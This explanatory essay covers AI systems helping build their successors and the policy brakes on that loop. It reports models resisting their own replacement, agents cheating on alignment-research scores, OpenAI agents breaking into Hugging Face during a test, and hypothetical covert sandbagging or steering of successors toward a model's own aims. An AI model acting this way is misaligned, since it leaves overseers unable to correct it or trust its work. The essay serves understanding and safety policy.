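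In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should upgrade its AI system. Each model was given the same 1,000 comparisons twice, once when told it was the system in use and once when told it was the proposed replacement. In each comparison, the replacement scored up to five percentage points higher on average. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when told it was that system, but recommended the upgrade when told it was the replacement.

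Thirteen of the 23 models contradicted themselves between roles in more than 40 per cent of comparisons. The rate was 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The contradictions were most common when the replacement was only slightly better. Models in the old system's role often cited drawbacks of switching that they dismissed in the other role. The researchers also asked models to judge as outsiders, and found that the inconsistency came mainly from models resisting replacement when they were in the old system's role.

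They then added a sentence to the instructions for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B:

| Added instruction | Contradictory answers, standard version | Contradictory answers, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer the same question | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
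| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The standard version resisted less when the successor was a continuation of itself, which fits the idea that a system might accept a successor that shares its aims. The same pattern is less certain in the reasoning version, because its resistance rate without any added instruction varied by about 15 points between runs. In both versions, telling the model to accept replacement reduced resistance much more. If one sentence can remove more than half of the resistance, much of that resistance probably comes from the role the model is playing rather than from a lasting aim.

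When the researchers used real models' names and published test results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger, including some with lower scores, so its low rate of contradictions may come from deferring too readily rather than from good judgement. A developer that relied on such a model to choose between candidates could end up with a worse successor.

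Models may also protect systems other than themselves. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes misbehaved to protect another model. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might be imitating how people protect one another.

None of these experiments asked a model to help build the system that would replace it. The closest evidence is Claude's everyday coding at Anthropic. Claude does this work willingly, but that doesn't show that all of the work is honest.

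### What refusal or interference would do to the pace

Some developers have published rules that apply when a model works on other models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells Claude to shape other models only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions of the people it works for, and not to preserve its own traits. If someone asks Claude for training data that could produce a harmful model, it may help, decline or ask for clarification, but it must not secretly corrupt the data. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, forbid models from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. These documents describe intended behaviour, and only testing can show whether the models comply.

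Declining to help and corrupting the data would affect the pace of progress differently. Open refusal slows the feedback loop. If Claude refused to work on its successors, most of the speedup that METR attributes to AI at Anthropic would disappear. Partial refusal could also matter if the loop were only just sustaining itself. If refusals kept a quarter of the benefit from reaching the next system, the reproduction number of 1.25 in the earlier example would fall to about 0.94, and the acceleration would fade.

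If a model refused to help build its replacement, the delay might be short, since a developer that noticed the refusal could retrain the model or use a different one. A model that secretly put in less effort would be harder to deal with, because its developer might blame the slow progress on a lack of chips or good ideas.

If a model helps willingly, only its abilities and the available chips limit how fast the loop runs. The same is true if the model does excellent work but covertly steers its successor towards its own aims. The successor could arrive on time and score well on every test of ability, so faster progress would not be evidence that the developer was getting the system it had asked for. If that successor then helped to train the next one, it could pass on the altered aims.

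## How successor-building changes the risks, and what could slow it

Letting AI systems build their successors would be dangerous even at today's pace of progress, because people could lose track of how the systems work and a flaw in one could spread to all later ones. A fast acceleration is a separate danger, since it would give society less time to respond, whoever built the systems. The two dangers need different remedies, because slowing down gives people more time, but a hidden flaw will remain unless someone uses that time to find it.

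### Less time, larger jumps and wider gaps

Speed would matter less if everything sped up equally, but Ord expects AI to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's efforts to understand what is happening. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. Computer security is more balanced, because AI can speed up both attack and defence, although organisations that are slow to act would still be vulnerable.

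Faster progress also means larger jumps between releases, unless developers release models more often. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a company that releases a model every six months gains about 7 points each time. At ten times that rate, it would gain about 70, more than four times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Ord worries that society would then have no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. The company could keep its jumps at 7 points by releasing a model every 18 days, but would have little time to test each one.

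Faster research would make a few months' lead in AI worth more. Ord thinks this makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues worry that checks on power would fail if someone could vastly outthink everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Within a state, automating government work could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

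Chan and colleagues also give reasons these harms might not follow. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. Even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. New abilities could spread fast enough to stop anyone from dominating, and better defences could make conflict less likely.

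These reasons are more reassuring about some harms than others. Slow manufacturing would delay a new physical weapon, but not a cyberattack. If new abilities spread quickly, no single company can dominate, but more people can misuse those abilities.

### Losing track of how the systems work

Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they will lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. An engineer who only approves finished training code, for example, may never learn why the alternatives failed. AI could do some of the checking, but nobody yet knows how to make it do this reliably, and recent systems have become harder to oversee. Some have already acted far outside their instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

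A system that builds its successor could also pass on its flaws. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI after it. A model could also pass on a flaw by accident. If it has a blind spot and writes the tests for its successor, the tests will probably have the same blind spot.

A simple calculation shows how small risks add up. Suppose each system passes on the intended aims with a probability of 0.98, independently of what happened before. The probability that the aims survive twenty handovers is:

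0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

If each handover carries an independent one-in-fifty risk, the total risk over twenty handovers is about one in three. If each generation takes a month, twenty handovers take less than two years.

But the handovers probably wouldn't be independent. Developers might check every successor with the same method, in which case the checks would all be sound or all be unreliable. The risk could also rise as systems become harder to understand. A later system, or the people working with it, might find and repair an earlier flaw. The table shows how much these possibilities matter.

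| Assumption | Chance that the twentieth successor has the intended aims |
|---|---|
| Each handover carries an independent 2% risk | 67% |
| The shared checking method has a 90% chance of being sound, with no risk. Otherwise each handover carries a 20% risk | 90% |
| The risk starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with each handover | 8% |
| Each handover carries a 2% risk, but each later handover has a 10% chance of repairing a flaw | 85% |

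The aims are more likely to survive with a shared method than with independent risks, even though the risk at the first handover is still 2 per cent on average. But if the shared method is unreliable, the aims have only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving all twenty handovers, and applying the same method again won't reveal the problem.

Repairing a flaw helps a great deal, but somebody has to notice the flaw first, and a system acting to keep its altered aims would try to hide them. It might also do serious damage before anyone repaired it. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the table doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is. It does show that finding and repairing flaws can matter as much as avoiding them.

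### Using AI to make AI safer

The same systems that speed up AI research could also speed up safety research, and might build successors that are easier to trust. The best evidence for this comes from two Anthropic projects that used teams of Claude agents as automated alignment researchers.

In the April 2026 project, agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap and human researchers closed 23 per cent. The setup was a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than themselves, with a weak model of half a billion parameters supplying the training answers for a stronger one of four billion. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often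 as they liked.

The agents developed their methods on data about which chat responses people prefer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also closed 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. Their second-best method worked in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. This was the only method they tested at that scale, and they suspect that they didn't apply it well.

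The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but concluded that people must still inspect the results and the methods.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems, covering ten kinds of bad behaviour such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a better way to train a small open model. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip. The agents couldn't copy a stronger model's answers, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly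 worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For all ten behaviours, the agents' methods improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

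The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. People also chose the problems and the tests. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An automated monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a luckier score.

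Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's score on a simulated safety audit to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

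This is the most direct evidence that a model can help make a stronger successor safer, but it has three weaknesses. The early version had already received some alignment training, so not all of the 65 per cent is due to Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the score on the same kind of audit, so it may have improved the score more than the behaviour. And the models were only two ECI points apart, about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, so making a much stronger successor safer could be harder.

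### Whether safety research would keep up

Safety research often lacks the clear measurements that help agents most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with capabilities research, where people can train a model, test it and adjust. Safety researchers can't release a dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they have to judge its safety from honesty tests, studies of a model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models.

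Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such judgements could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Training agents to win human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves those they miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose three checks each miss a certain flaw 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in one case in 1,000, but if they always fail together, in one case in ten.

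Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is safe. If one assessment is wrong, a misaligned system could end up helping to assess its own successor. Researchers in most sciences discover mistakes when later experiments fail, but here such a failure might be a catastrophe.

That last argument is less convincing for today's systems. When they cheat or break out of a test, people can usually study what went wrong and try to fix it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show most of these problems. He calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. But people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them, which is another reason to avoid large jumps in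 capability.

Safety experiments may also take longer. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures will sometimes appear only after an agent has worked for days. One chip can run 1,440 half-hour experiments in a 30-day month, but only ten that last three days. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running, and think alignment may otherwise improve more slowly than capability.

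AI will probably speed up safety research, but less than it speeds up capability research. If it made safety research three times as fast and capability research ten times as fast, a year would bring three years of safety progress and ten of capability progress. Slowing capability research alone would narrow this gap, but the two kinds of research overlap, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better research assistant.

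### Where a brake could act

Reporting would help governments judge whether they need to slow the feedback loop, though it doesn't slow the loop by itself. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how they divide their spending, and what goes wrong when they use AI systems internally. Existing rules either cover internal use poorly or don't specify what to measure.

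Human review keeps a new system out of research until people have examined it. How much this slows progress depends on the generation time. The table assumes that each generation is 20 per cent more capable than the last and that no other work happens during the review.

| Time added for review | Yearly growth if a generation otherwise takes one month | Yearly growth if it otherwise takes six months |
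|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9-fold | 1.44-fold |
| Half a month | 4.3-fold | 1.40-fold |
| Two months | 2.1-fold | 1.31-fold |
| Three months | 1.7-fold | 1.28-fold |

A two-month review of each generation barely affects a slow loop but removes most of the growth from a fast one, so it has the most effect when people most need the time. The review also sets a minimum time between generations, which rules out a singularity by Ord's theorem.

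The actual slowdown could be smaller, because developers can keep doing research with the previous model while they wait. They could also save up improvements and put more of them into each generation. If a two-month review lengthened the cycle from one month to three, but each generation improved by 73 per cent instead of 20, capability would still grow 8.9-fold a year. Society would then get the larger jumps that Ord warns about.

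How much a review helps also depends on the quality of the examination. In the inheritance example, a two-month wait in which nobody learned anything would leave the chance that the aims survive all twenty handovers at 67 per cent. Halving the risk at each handover from 2 to 1 per cent would raise that chance to 82 per cent.

A limit on capability gains would prevent large jumps more directly. Ord mentions a maximum increase per month, or compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. But capability is difficult to measure. A developer usually has to train a model before finding out how capable it is, so the limit would mostly control how the company used the model. A model could also become much better at AI research while its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

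Limits on compute take effect earlier, during experiments and training runs. In Jones's equation, cutting the supply of chips to a tenth makes research ten times slower if λ is 1 and about three times slower if λ is 0.5. If progress was accelerating, it would continue to do so, but from a lower starting speed. A fixed limit on training compute would also weaken over time. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, then after two years a developer could do as much with the permitted compute as it could have done with nine times that amount at the start.

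A pause stops part of the loop. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers pause together whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The effect of a pause depends on what it covers. If a company delays a training run but continues its research, it will start the run later with better algorithms, and the next model may improve more on the previous one.

All of these brakes would also delay the benefits of AI. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, so a slowdown could also harm people who need those cures. The case for a slowdown is stronger if it is short and people use it to prevent irreversible harms.

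### Competition and verification

A developer that slows down alone may fall behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a company that paused for even three months could lose its lead without slowing the field much. Amodei replies that good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers. But practices that burden a company little, such as admitting outside evaluators, are likely to spread more easily than ones that make it lose its lead.

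Companies could avoid this problem by slowing down together, but Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Countries face the same problem. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China so that American companies have time to be careful, but he also wants China to cooperate on safety. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

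Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. Outsiders can see a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether its chips are serving customers or running AI systems that do research. A ban on using new models for capability research would be especially hard to enforce, because a company could describe that work as safety research. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. This could work at companies that cooperate, but it is harder to imagine between rival states.

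Governments could also abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed scheme could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the regulator. He also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers. Exempting developers far from the frontier would make it easier for newcomers to compete, but it would not control the regulator.

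### Appeals and pauses in 2026

Calls to slow down became much more prominent in 2026. Employees of AI companies published a letter in July, and Amodei linked to it when he proposed "pacing the frontier" in September. By then both leading developers had paused some of their work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

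Amodei based his September appeal on AI's growing role in building the next generation and on the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, setting common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, even if companies held back what it produced.

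President Trump refused. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The White House later agreed to a voluntary accord with AI companies that called for similar outside scrutiny, but the accord put no legal limit on the pace of development. Later in September, after more of its agents had broken out of their restrictions, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

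Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both companies kept releasing frontier models during the autumn despite these pauses, saying they meant to slow down rather than stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it went public. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Four are risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and the power to block training or use when safeguards fall behind. The fifth acts directly on the feedback loop, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes it as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. If a generation otherwise took a month, this wait would have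 roughly the effect shown in the last two rows of the review table.

Anthropic chose a shorter wait of 14 days for itself and exempted safety work. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that the trial has begun, while InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes it as planned. Two weeks is enough for some tests, but it would barely slow a loop that takes six months.

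Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. The staff moves may matter more than the delay, because they increase how much safety work gets done in the time available. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, six more weeks of research would make the training run about 13 per cent more efficient.

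Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted them to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, whereas Amodei considers a complete halt neither possible nor desirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democratic leaders have called for an AI safety bill, and their party takes control of Congress in January, but Trump could still oppose such a bill. Anthropic must also decide in January whether its next model is ready to train, and has said it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.
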